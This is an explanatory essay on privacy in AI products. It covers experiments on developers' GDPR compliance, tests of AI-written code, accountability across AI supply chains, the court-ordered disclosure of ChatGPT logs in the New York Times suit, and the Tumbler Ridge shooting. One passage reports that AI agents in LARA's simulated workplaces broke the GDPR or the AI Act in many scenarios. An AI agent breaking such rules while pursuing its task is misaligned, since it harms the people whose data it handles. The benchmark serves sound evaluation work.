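### An experiment that would settle it

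A company could distinguish between the four explanations by randomly assigning new users to one of three sign-up screens, with training switched on, switched off, or left for the user to choose with two equal buttons. A random half of each group would also read a short, plain account of what training involves and answer a question to check that they understood it. Half of all the users, chosen in a separate random draw, would be offered a private mode with the same features at no extra charge.

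If most people chose "yes" on the neutral screen after passing the check, and few used the private mode, the companies would be right that users accept their data practices, and the surveys would have overstated people's objections. A sharp rise in refusals among those who saw the explanation would point to ignorance. If people ignored the explanation but many used the private mode, a lack of alternatives would better account for their acceptance. Resignation is the hardest to detect, because resigned users may distrust the private mode as well. The company could test for it by having an outside auditor vouch for the mode to some users and not others.

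The experiment would need about 1,350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 7% to 10%. A service with hundreds of millions of users could recruit them in minutes. Companies already hold some of the evidence. OpenAI and Google offer temporary chats that they don't use for training, and they could compare how often people choose these for health questions and for recipes. Meta could publish the share of Muse users who have connected an inbox and the share who later disconnected it.

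## Whether the obstacle is developers' knowledge or organisations' incentives

When users leave a setting alone, they accept what somebody inside the company, perhaps an engineer, chose for them. Suppose an engineer lets a chatbot's memory feature save health details, and it records that a user's partner has multiple sclerosis. She may not have known that the GDPR gives extra protection to a diagnosis. Or she may have known and objected, but been overruled because the launch was three days away.

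If developers lack knowledge and tools, companies should train and equip them. But if deadlines, performance targets and managers make privacy a low priority, most trained developers will understand the privacy problem and still release the feature.

The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If knowledge is the obstacle, we would expect most developers who break the rules to be unaware of it, a warning or access to an expert to prevent most violations, and developers who know more to do clearly better. If incentives are the obstacle, we would expect developers to be able to identify a problem and still leave it in the product. Tools should then improve risk assessments more than they improve products, and changing deadlines, bonuses or the right to block a launch should change the results.

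Developers' accounts support both explanations, so observing what developers do helps to decide between them. Researchers have tested the effect of knowledge more often than that of incentives, probably because giving advice is easier than reorganising a company.

### Thirty developers and a health app

Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Sorry for bugging you so much*, paid 30 software developers €315 each to work for up to five hours on an app for booking doctors' appointments and storing medical records. All worked in software, though six gave a student or apprentice role as their job title, and half had three years' experience or less.

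The app was not an AI system, so the results apply to AI products only as far as developers work the same way on both. The researchers ran the study in a laboratory partly because AI assistants were becoming popular and they wanted to control how participants got help. The paper doesn't mention an outright ban on these assistants. One participant asked Microsoft's Copilot how to delete data lawfully, and the other 29 didn't use an AI assistant.

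The researchers randomly assigned the developers to three groups of ten. The control group's instructions did not mention privacy. The researchers asked the second group for solutions that complied with privacy rules. They gave the third group the same request and also let it ask a certified data protection officer questions through a chat window.

After a warm-up and a simple repair, everyone worked on three tasks that could easily lead to a breach of the GDPR:

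- delete the account of a user who had asked to be removed
- let doctors search for past treatments of a disease
- send advertising emails to the app's users

In the deletion task, a developer could make the feature work by removing or anonymising the user's records in the live database. But the app also kept backups, and the earlier repair task had involved the backup function so that every developer would know about them. Unless the developer also removed the user from the backups, the user's medical records would still exist and could reappear if someone restored the database.

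Twenty-five of the 30 developers deleted the patient from the live database, but the researchers judged only three solutions fully compliant. One participant removed the patient's data from one backup but missed the others. Another anonymised the main table but left the patient's ID number elsewhere. A third deleted every backup, which removed the patient's data but left no backup of the other patients' data.

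### How the researchers counted

Thirty developers each had three tasks, for 90 possible solutions. Horstmann's team judged 79 of these non-compliant and 11 fully compliant. The paper also reports 3, 6 and 8 compliant "attempts" in the three groups, but these counts include partly compliant solutions.

| Group | Fully compliant | Partly compliant | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of privacy | 1 of 30 | 2 | 3 |
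| Privacy prompt | 3 of 30 | 3 | 6 |
| Privacy prompt and expert | 7 of 30 | 1 | 8 |

The 79 failures include six partly compliant solutions and the features that participants never finished. Excluding the unfinished features makes little difference to the compliance rate. Participants got 58 of the 90 features working, and at most eight of those (about 14%) were fully compliant, compared with 12% of all 90.

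None of the 13 working advertising features checked whether users had agreed to receive advertising. The two compliant solutions came from people in the expert group who built a consent check but never got the emails working. Both used about the full five hours. At work, a manager who counted finished features would have marked them down for not finishing.

The prompt and the expert seem to have helped, but the groups were small. One of the ten people in the control group, three in the prompted group and five of the ten in the expert group produced at least one fully compliant solution. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the control and expert groups about one time in seven. Horstmann's team present the study as qualitative and don't claim that the results apply to developers in general.

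Only four of the ten people who could consult the expert did so. Five of their 12 solutions were fully compliant, compared with two of the 18 from the six who never asked. The expert's advice may have made the difference, or conscientious people may have been more likely to ask. One developer checked whether the user's data had to be deleted from the backups too, and later said the answer was "kind of obvious". Another felt uneasy about their own proposal to send everyone the advertisement with a link to opt out of future ones, and asked the expert first. This participant also apologised for "bugging you so much". A third, who never used the chat, was afraid of asking too much.

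### Seeing the problem and leaving it in

Right after the programming session, the researchers interviewed the developers about each task. Many could describe the problem they had just failed to solve.

| Task | Named the problem in the interview | Fully compliant solution |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the user from the backups too | 10 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Limit which patients a doctor can search | 28 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
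| Get consent before sending advertising | 22 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

To comply, a developer generally has to notice a problem and then act on it. Adding up the three tasks, developers named the problem in 60 of 90 cases and solved it fully in 11, so roughly

$$\underbrace{0.12}_{\text{complies}} \approx \underbrace{0.67}_{\text{notices}} \times \underbrace{0.18}_{\text{acts, having noticed}}$$

If training had made everyone notice every problem and changed nothing else, the share of compliant solutions would have risen only from 12% to 18%. If everyone who noticed a problem had solved it, it would have risen to 67%.

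This calculation probably exaggerates how much developers noticed while they were programming, because some may have seen a problem only when the interviewer asked about privacy. Fixing a problem also takes skill. Fourteen participants mentioned technical inexperience, for example with the software framework the app used, and six said they lacked experience with data protection. The search task produced the most compliant solutions, probably because developers could reuse the app's existing permission system. For the advertising task, they had to build a consent system from scratch. Lack of knowledge therefore explains some of the failure to act, because some developers who saw a problem did not know how to fix it.

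Other reasons had little to do with knowledge. Ten participants pointed to code that was already in the app and that they did not consider their responsibility. One had doubts about the advertising emails but built the feature anyway, reasoning "you want it, and then you get it." Another admitted to being too lazy. Twelve of the 30 had no confidence that their solutions complied with the law, but only four participants searched online for information about privacy.

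These developers neglected privacy even though they had no manager and most stopped well before the time limit, so deadlines can't be the whole explanation. But they may have brought their habits from work. Many concentrated on making the feature work, and 22 talked about security when the interviewer asked about privacy. The payment was the same whether or not the code complied, and no real patient could be harmed. Seven said they would have raised their concerns with a superior or colleagues at work, which the experiment gave them no way to do. Developers might therefore do better in a company that listens to objections than they did in the laboratory.

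### Where knowledge does run out

Another experiment by the same research group, *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*, tested knowledge more directly, because nobody had to write code. Thirty freelance developers read a description of a fitness app that contained ten privacy problems, such as having no limit on how long it kept data. They listed problems and remedies in three ten-minute rounds, first using only their own knowledge, then using the web and ChatGPT in random order.

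On average, participants added 5.2 points from their own knowledge, 1.8 from the web and 9.9 with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT average is misleading because some people pasted in its whole answer, and one of them added 74 points. The medians were 5 points from their own knowledge, 1.5 from the web and 4.5 with ChatGPT.

People who rated their knowledge of data protection as moderate or better listed an average of 18.7 points over all three rounds, against 15.2 for the others, but their median was lower, at 11.5 against 13. Self-rated knowledge was therefore a poor predictor of who would find the problems.

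The developers and ChatGPT both did badly at spotting the reuse of personal data, which matters a great deal for chatbots. The fitness company planned to reuse its customers' data to improve the app, much as an AI company trains on chats. Only four developers and six of ChatGPT's answers mentioned this as a problem, while 24 of ChatGPT's answers mentioned the missing retention period. The practitioners whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had also rarely mentioned data reuse. Many developers probably do need to learn that data collected for one purpose isn't automatically available for another.

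### When AI writes the code

AI coding tools might make up for developers' limited knowledge of privacy law, since a model trained on the GDPR may be able to apply it. The 2026 tests of AI-written code are little help in judging this because they mostly measure security, and a secure email function can still send advertising to people who never agreed to it.

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) asked seven popular models for code in the way developers do. All seven wrote code with vulnerabilities, most of high or critical severity. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications made by "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and an AI agent writes all of it. It warns that people without expertise can publish such programs without understanding how they work, so nobody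 may check the agent's security decisions.

Some tests measure privacy more directly. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) looked for real personal details in code written by models. For DeepSeek-V3, 13 of 378 usable outputs involving names (3.4%) and 12 of 198 involving addresses (6.1%) passed all three checks for such details, which were an AI judge, a search of the code-sharing site GitHub and a human check. A program with no such leaks could still harm privacy by keeping data for too long.

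Default settings also matter. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items, such as apps, built with four popular tools. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools made apps public by default. The creators may not have known this, but the toolmakers chose the default, and public apps are good advertising for their tools.

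The test that comes closest to measuring legal compliance is LARA, built by the Dutch non-profit Aithos. It places AI agents in simulated workplaces and checks whether they break the GDPR or the EU's AI Act. *Major AI Models Consistently Break EU Regulations, Study Shows* (Chandler, 2026) reported on 1 June that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, complied in 54% of the scenarios. A leaderboard from a week later, reproduced by the company Moltrust (2026), put Claude Opus 4.8 first with 63% and Kimi K2.6 last with 7%.

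These models could almost certainly explain the main rules of the GDPR. Their results therefore suggest that knowing a rule isn't enough to make an AI agent follow it either, perhaps because the agent focuses on its assigned task. The figures come from invented situations, though, so they don't show how often agents break the law in ordinary use.

AI could also help to check code. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) tests whether eight language models and three other methods can identify which articles of the GDPR a piece of Android code violates. But *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (2025) cites a survey in which more than 64% of practitioners distrusted AI assistants' handling of privacy requirements.

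No published study seems to have given AI coding agents the tasks that Horstmann's team used and scored their solutions the same way. The test would be easy to run because the team has published the app and the instructions. If an agent removed the user from the backups without being told to, companies could cheaply fill this gap in developers' knowledge. The advertising task would show whether the agent questioned an instruction or carried it out, as most of the developers did.

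### What codes and tools achieve

Researchers have proposed many tools for putting AI principles into practice. In *From What to How* (2020), Jessica Morley and colleagues sorted them by ethical principle and stage of development. They found that much of the effort had gone into explaining the decisions of models developers had already built, and that many tools were immature. An engineer deciding what a memory feature should save needs help earlier, while she can still change the design.

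The simplest tool is a code of ethics. In the experiment that Mittelstadt cited, Andrew McNamara and colleagues (2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) influences decisions. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short cases involving ethical decisions in software work, and instructed some of them to consider the code. The researchers observed no difference between the decisions of those participants and the rest.

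With only 168 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. If the two groups were about equal in size, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of at least 0.4 standard deviations. The participants were also judging written cases, where they gave up nothing by choosing the right answer. Developers' lack of knowledge and organisations' incentives can each explain the result, because a general code teaches developers few specifics and gives them no power over a launch.

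*Privy* offers much more detailed help, guiding people who are not privacy experts through an assessment of a planned AI product. They describe how the product might be used or misused and what data it needs, choose the most important of 12 types of privacy risk, and propose ways to reduce them. One version is a worksheet, and the other uses an AI model, GPT-4.1, to suggest risks and generate questions that prompt ideas.

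In the test, 12 practitioners used each version. Each practitioner assessed one of two invented products, either a tool that summarised online meetings or one that helped social media users choose who could see a post. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the assessments from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), without knowing which version had produced them.

| Statement the experts rated | AI version | Worksheet |
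|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The risk could cause significant harm | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan is effective against the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

The AI version scored about one point higher on every measure. For the worksheet, the experts' average rating of the plans fell between "slightly disagree" and "slightly agree", so the worksheet helped people identify risks more than solve them. The practitioners were more optimistic and rated their own plans effective for 78% of the risks.

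The test had no group that worked without either version, so it can't show how much the worksheet helped compared with having none. In the AI group, the experts were rating text that GPT-4.1 had partly written. Those ratings are weak evidence that the practitioners learned more about privacy, though this doesn't matter if a company only needs better assessments.

An assessment also has to reach someone who can act on it. One participant said "it's ultimately up to leadership to decide" whether to deal with the risks. Another expected a boss to reply that privacy was not the first priority. A third thought developers would not show their reports to management because they "wouldn't want to get in trouble" for having missed something. If that is common, even an excellent tool could produce reports that its users have a reason to hide.

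### Deadlines, targets and authority

People whose job is to put ethics into products describe the same obstacle. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed such workers at technology companies and found three main barriers. Companies organised their work around product launches, so ethics came second. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers depended on to get anything done.

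The company can count how many people return to the chatbot each day, but it has no comparable figure for partners whose diagnoses the memory feature did not save. An employee who argues for saving less is therefore setting an unmeasured harm against a number that managers see every week. Ali's team found that people who raised such issues took a considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

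Bogdana Rakova and colleagues had reached similar conclusions in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), after interviewing 26 practitioners. Companies often acted only after outside pressure, such as criticism in the press, and performance targets seldom rewarded responsible AI work. Interviewees wanted companies to consider ethical problems before launch and to reward the people who dealt with them.

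Interviews like these are good evidence of the obstacles ethics workers face, but a poor way to measure the effect of those obstacles. An ethics worker whose advice the company ignored may blame the company's incentives when the advice was impractical. Neither study compared similar teams with and without tight deadlines.

Company interviews in Spain lend more support to the knowledge explanation. In *Operationalising AI Ethics* (2022), Javier Camacho Ibáñez and Mónica Villas Olmeda used 22 interviews and two focus groups to study how companies applied their principles. Their recommendations included training on ethical issues, a code of ethics and rules for particular sectors. A company that has only recently started using AI may well lack expertise that a large AI developer has.

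The broadest evidence comes from *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2025), a survey of 1,000 organisations in 20 industries by Anka Reuel and colleagues. The survey distinguished an organisation's policies and governance from the measures it had applied to its AI systems, and found a gap between planning and execution. The true gap may be wider, because the organisations reported on themselves and probably gave too favourable an account. An organisation with a privacy policy presumably has somebody who understands it, so the gap fits the incentives explanation slightly better, though some of it may reflect the time it takes to change existing systems.

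### What happened to review teams in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes at Meta affect both knowledge and authority. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks in new features. Previously, human reviewers generally had to approve a feature before launch. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system. Meta said it was automating low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones. In October 2025 it cut jobs in the division responsible for these reviews.

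The test of Privy suggests that an AI system can help product teams spot risks they would have missed, so Meta's reviews may become better informed. But a human reviewer can ask a question that isn't on the form, and can refuse to approve the feature until someone answers it. An automated review depends on what is written by the product team, which wants to launch. Whether the change weakens privacy depends largely on how many harmful features the system classifies as low-risk, and Meta has not published that figure.

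OpenAI also reorganised in February 2026, when it disbanded its mission alignment team, a small group that had explained the company's mission to staff and the public, and moved its members to other roles. The group did not review privacy, so the change is little evidence of how the company handles chats, but it is an example of the frequent reorganisation that Ali's interviewees complained about.

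### Weighing the two explanations

Lack of knowledge is a real obstacle, particularly for freelancers and small companies. Developers often fail to notice when data is reused for a new purpose, and many don't know how to build a proper consent system. But a prompt and easy access to an expert raised the number of fully compliant solutions only from one in 30 to seven in 30, so most of the problem remained.

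At large AI companies, incentives probably explain more than gaps in developers' knowledge. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT without a final retention policy, somebody there almost certainly knew that it needed one. But the evidence for this explanation is of a weaker kind, mostly interviews and single cases. No study seems to have randomly varied developers' deadlines, rewards or authority and then examined the privacy of what they built.

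Researchers could start by repeating the health app experiment with four groups. Half the developers would first get a short lesson that described the three problems and included sample code for solving them. Separately, half would earn a bonus for each working feature, and the others would earn the same bonus only if the feature also passed a privacy check. A suitable model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_K K + \beta_I I + \beta_{KI} K I$$

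where $p$ is the probability that a solution complies, $K$ is 1 for developers who had the lesson, and $I$ is 1 for those whose bonus depended on privacy. If knowledge is the main obstacle, $\beta_K$ will be large and $\beta_I$ small. If incentives are, the reverse will hold. A large positive $\beta_{KI}$ would mean that the lesson and the bonus work much better together than their separate effects would suggest.

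Researchers would need about 40 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 30% between two of the groups. This estimate allows for the fact that one person's three solutions tend to be similar. At €315 each, 160 developers would cost about €50,000 before bonuses.

Laboratory bonuses are still a poor substitute for career incentives. A large company could run a better test by assigning a privacy engineer to each product team and letting a randomly chosen half of the engineers block launches, while the rest could only give advice. Both groups of teams would have the same expertise available, so any consistent difference between their products would come from the power to block launches. Outside auditors who didn't know which engineers had that power would then check the released features, including what each one stored about people who had never used it.

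## Who answers for harm, and what that costs in privacy

An engineer who could block a launch would also be an obvious person to question if it went wrong, but few AI products have anyone like that. Suppose an AI agent that handles the woman's email mentions her partner's multiple sclerosis in a message to his employer. She typed the diagnosis and connected her inbox. One team designed the memory feature that stored the diagnosis, another trained the model, a product manager chose the default setting, and a different company wrote the email software. Each of them can blame someone else, and often they are partly right.

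This is the problem of many hands, a term the political theorist Dennis Thompson coined in 1980 for a similar difficulty with government officials. To assign responsibility, someone has to reconstruct what happened, and with a chatbot the best evidence is usually the conversations. To protect privacy, a company should keep few of them and show them to almost nobody, but holding it to account requires keeping more of them and letting more people see them.

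### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 Nissenbaum described "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability for harm done by computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, updated the barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) for machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote.

The problem of many hands can arise at several levels at once. Nobody in a company makes every decision. Teams write separate parts of a program and borrow other parts from outside, and the finished program depends on other programs and on hardware that may fail. Machine learning adds more people. One group frames the task and collects the data, another chooses a type of model, another trains it many times and picks the version that scores best, and another monitors it in use. Many developers also start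 from a model that a large company has already trained, which is itself the work of many people.

Another barrier is the habit of calling errors "bugs", as if nobody were to blame for them. Programmers have long said that bugs are inevitable, and machine learning makes the excuse more plausible. Cooper's team imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developer expects six wrong answers in every hundred, so a patient who gets one would struggle to show that anyone was careless. In January 2024, OpenAI similarly called ChatGPT's word-for-word copying of news articles "a rare bug".

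People also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part but has no intentions. Cooper's team think the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" encourages the same mistake, because it assigns accountability to software and draws attention away from the people who built it and chose to use it.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies own what they sell, but they use click-through terms to disclaim responsibility for what it does. The woman accepted such terms, but her partner, who would suffer most from the email, never agreed to any.

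Cooper's team think blame can be assigned even when many people contribute to a system. They call tracing harm through a chain of models a solvable technical challenge. But tracing requires someone to have kept a record at each step.

### How engineers pass responsibility along

Many engineers don't expect anyone to trace harm back to them. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about how they dealt with the questions in responsible AI guidelines, such as who their work might harm. The engineers readily agreed that harm could happen, but usually thought preventing it was the job of someone else in the supply chain.

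| What the engineer made | Where he placed the responsibility |
|---|---|
| A general method for improving the accuracy of models | Nowhere in particular, since any machine learning can be abused |
| A demonstration of machine translation, assembled from ready-made parts | With the client who finally puts the translation service into use |
| Virtual reality software for defence companies | Partly with the program managers who dealt with the customers |

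Engineers far from the user expected people nearer to the user to deal with harm. One compared himself to the maker of a machine for producing pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels. He said he did not know how to stop the harm because "I didn't make the gun". A translation engineer did not look for bias, thinking that whoever used the work next would know about it. But a virtual reality engineer who worked quite near the user was relieved that he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

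Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that a programmer can use without knowing what is inside them. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but the engineers extended it from code to people and treated their obligations to others as something somebody else would handle. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and spare capacity of conventional ones, which makes failures harder to trace and correct. If so, engineers are relying on a separation that doesn't exist. A flaw in a pre-trained model passes into every product built on it.

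Privacy fared better than most subjects in these interviews. Nearly half of the engineers mentioned privacy laws or similar rules in their company or industry, which gave them a shared vocabulary for at least some harms. But one engineer, filling in a privacy questionnaire about a speech dataset, could not say how his company secured its storage because the IT department handled that. Other teams gave their ethics paperwork to contractors. A form completed this way may satisfy the company's approval process even if nobody who signs it knows whether the answers are true.

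Some of the engineers did act. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection into face recognition. On another team, an engineer watched training videos of garment workers who worked from six in the morning to nine at night, and realised that the client's "object tracking" would report them for resting. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away. This worked, but it left no record of any objection, and the client could take the same request to another supplier.

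Widder and Nafus recruited interviewees through public email addresses, existing contacts and paid services, and all but one were men. They did the interviews before ChatGPT appeared, when fewer engineers could see how the public used their work. The study is good evidence of how engineers reason about responsibility, but little evidence of how often harm results.

The remedies they propose differ in ambition. A company could attach a record of known flaws to each model and let every later user add to it. Customers could include questions about consent and data in their contracts, as buyers of physical goods already do. Or developers could give up general-purpose parts and build each system with the people it will affect, which would be slow and expensive. Contracts seem the most promising for privacy, because large customers already use them to stop AI companies from training on their data.

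### Where each group places the duty

Users divide responsibility for harm between themselves and the companies, as interviews by Kwesi and colleagues showed. Engineers tend to assign it to others further down the chain. Companies often shift it to the user, through their terms of service or by arguing that someone misused the product.

The law deals with harms that involve many people by naming a responsible party in advance. The GDPR, for example, names the organisation in charge of personal data, whichever engineer made the mistake. Cooper's team note that the accountable party need not have caused the harm, and that a society may choose it because it can pay or because it can explain what happened. This works well for a breach of privacy rules. A lawsuit for negligence or copyright infringement is harder, because the claimant has to show what the company or its product did, and the company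 holds most of the evidence.

### The New York Times and 20 million chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, saying that they had used its articles without permission to build AI products. It also said that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. OpenAI replied in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the newspaper had gone to "elaborate lengths" to manipulate prompts until the model did so. By that account, whoever wrote the prompts is responsible. One way to check OpenAI's account is to look at what ordinary users asked for and received.

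On 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs. According to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the order covered temporary chats and paying customers' API output, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. Users who had deleted a chat, or chosen a temporary one because the subject was delicate, lost the protection they had been promised. OpenAI fought the order and says it restored users' control over their chats.

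The dispute then moved from keeping chats to handing them over. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The Decoder reports that the newspaper later asked for 120 million and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI nevertheless opposed giving the publishers all 20 million.

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | OpenAI must preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete |
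| November 2025 | OpenAI must hand over 20 million de-identified chats in full |
| December 2025 | Wang refuses to reconsider |
| 5 January 2026 | The district court upholds the order |
| 9 March 2026 | OpenAI must hand over 88 million more |

OpenAI argued that the chats were private conversations of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A spokesperson, citing the company's security chief, said that releasing the chats would ignore long-standing privacy standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*. The company also pointed out that newspapers have often defended people's right to privacy.

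American courts let each side demand evidence that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case, which means weighing its value against the burden of producing it. Wang found the chats relevant to whether OpenAI had infringed copyright and to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated the evidence. In weighing the burden, she considered that the sample was a small part of what the Times had first demanded, that OpenAI would remove identifying details, and that a protective order limited what the publishers could do with the chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she thought OpenAI had failed to explain how users' privacy was at risk under that order. A ruling on 5 January confirmed the handover (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*).

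Her reasoning is persuasive on the risk to an average user. A lawyer working under a court order, on a computer that prevents copying, is less alarming than many other people who might read a chat. But the safeguards are incomplete. If 70% of the chats contained personal details, as in the WildChat sample, and masking missed a detail in one of every hundred of these, about 140,000 chats would still have one, though some of those details would be names of fictional characters. Masking also leaves the subject matter, so a chat without the partner's name would still include his illness, drug and age.

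The users had no say, and most probably never learned whether their chats were in the sample, which came from December 2022 to November 2024. Business, education and API customers were exempt, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so the loss of privacy again fell on individuals rather than organisations. OpenAI says that Wang also relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its own users' conversations in a different case, so another company's decision counted against ChatGPT users.

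### Why the sample had to be so large

OpenAI now uses the 20 million chats in its defence. Its expert found 24 instances of verbatim copying in them, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), which summarises the company's brief of 23 October. That is about 1.2 per million chats. OpenAI also says the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates. The count depends on what the expert treated as verbatim, and even a tiny rate can add up to a large total across billions of chats.

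Rare events need large samples. If copying occurs at a rate $r$ per chat, the chance that a random sample of $n$ chats contains no example at all is approximately

$$\Pr(\text{none}) = e^{-rn}$$

If the copying rate $r$ is 1.2 per million chats, a sample of 200,000 chats would have about a 79% chance of containing no copying, and a sample of two million about a 9% chance. The sample of 20 million would almost certainly contain some, and would measure the rate to within about 40%. The rarity of copying helps OpenAI's defence, but it also meant that the court needed millions of strangers' conversations to measure the rate.

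OpenAI could have searched the chats itself and handed over only the matches, which would have exposed very few people. But the publishers would have had to trust the company they were suing to choose the evidence. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs and concealing for two years that it had tools for searching its data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A neutral, court-appointed expert could have searched all the chats and given both sides the matches and the totals. That would have protected users' privacy better than opening the whole sample to the publishers, without leaving the search to OpenAI.

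The order of 9 March 2026 concerned 88 million chats from before OpenAI installed a filter to block the copying of books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The chats should therefore show what the model did without that filter. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that OpenAI had only recently discovered them. The parties were to discuss privacy protections in a confidential settlement conference. With the earlier 20 million, the total came to 108 million, 12 million short of the 120 million that OpenAI had resisted producing on privacy grounds.

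The court has not yet decided whether training on the articles was lawful. Both sides asked District Judge Sidney Stein in September 2026 to rule on this without a trial, and on 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

### If the company had kept less

A critic could answer OpenAI's privacy argument by saying that a company that keeps less data has less to disclose. OpenAI kept ordinary chats until users deleted them. If it had deleted them after 30 days, as it did with temporary chats, it would have held only about a month of them when the Times sued, and no judge could have ordered it to hand over the rest.

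This is a good reply, and it weakens the company's claim to be defending users from the newspaper, but it is incomplete. Many users want to keep their old chats, and a court can suspend deletion once a lawsuit begins, as the order of May 2025 did. To be sure of keeping chats private, a company would have to encrypt them so that it could not read them itself.

Keeping less data would also hurt people with good reasons to sue. If the agent's email had led to the partner losing his job, he would need the stored note and the agent's log to prove where his employer got the information. Deleting both promptly would have protected his privacy but left him without that evidence. The publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting logs, which a claimant's lawyer would call destroying evidence but a privacy advocate might call data minimisation.

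Companies could partly avoid this by keeping different records for different purposes. To show who was responsible for the email, an auditor needs to know which software version sent it, which setting allowed it and who approved that setting. None of this requires the text of anyone else's chats. Cases about copyright or violence are harder because the dispute is about what the chatbot said.

### Tumbler Ridge

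On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She shot her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another and kept using the chatbot, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

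When OpenAI banned the account, its staff debated whether to tell the police. The company decided not to because the account did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Canadian privacy law did not force that decision, since it lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. OpenAI had to judge whether violent messages from one user among hundreds of millions amounted to such an emergency.

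It is uncertain whether a report would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A warning about the chats might have made them look again, or they might only have added it to their existing file. The case for reporting rests on the chance that it would have helped. That chance was probably not small, because nobody outside the company knew what she had been typing.

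OpenAI changed its criteria within weeks. It told the Canadian government that it could now refer a user to the police even if the chats did not mention a target, a method and a time, and that under the new rules it would have reported the June 2025 account. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return. This also reduces privacy, because to recognise one person across several accounts, a company has to collect something that stays the same, such as a phone number or device details, from every user.

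Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. In Bovens's terms, someone who apologises gives an explanation and accepts judgement, but the town, as the forum, could not impose consequences. The survivors, the victims' families and the province of British Columbia have since sued OpenAI in California, alleging negligence.

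### What the governments did

The federal government had introduced a digital safety bill, C-34, earlier in 2026. It would require chatbot companies to act responsibly, reduce the risk of harmful content and have protocols for users in crisis over self-harm, suicide or violence. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked for changes to the Criminal Code as well, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law was already "technology-neutral". Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agreed that the Code needed no change. He thought the bill would make these cases easier to argue in court by giving AI companies defined legal duties.

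Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has argued that the law should require AI companies to be transparent rather than to report users to the police. The case for this is strong. If the law punishes a company for failing to report an attacker but never for reporting an innocent person, the company's safest policy is to report anyone it has doubts about. It would also have a reason to read more chats more closely. If a company had to publish its threshold for reporting, the number of accounts it refers and how it reaches decisions, outsiders could criticise a bad rule before someone died.

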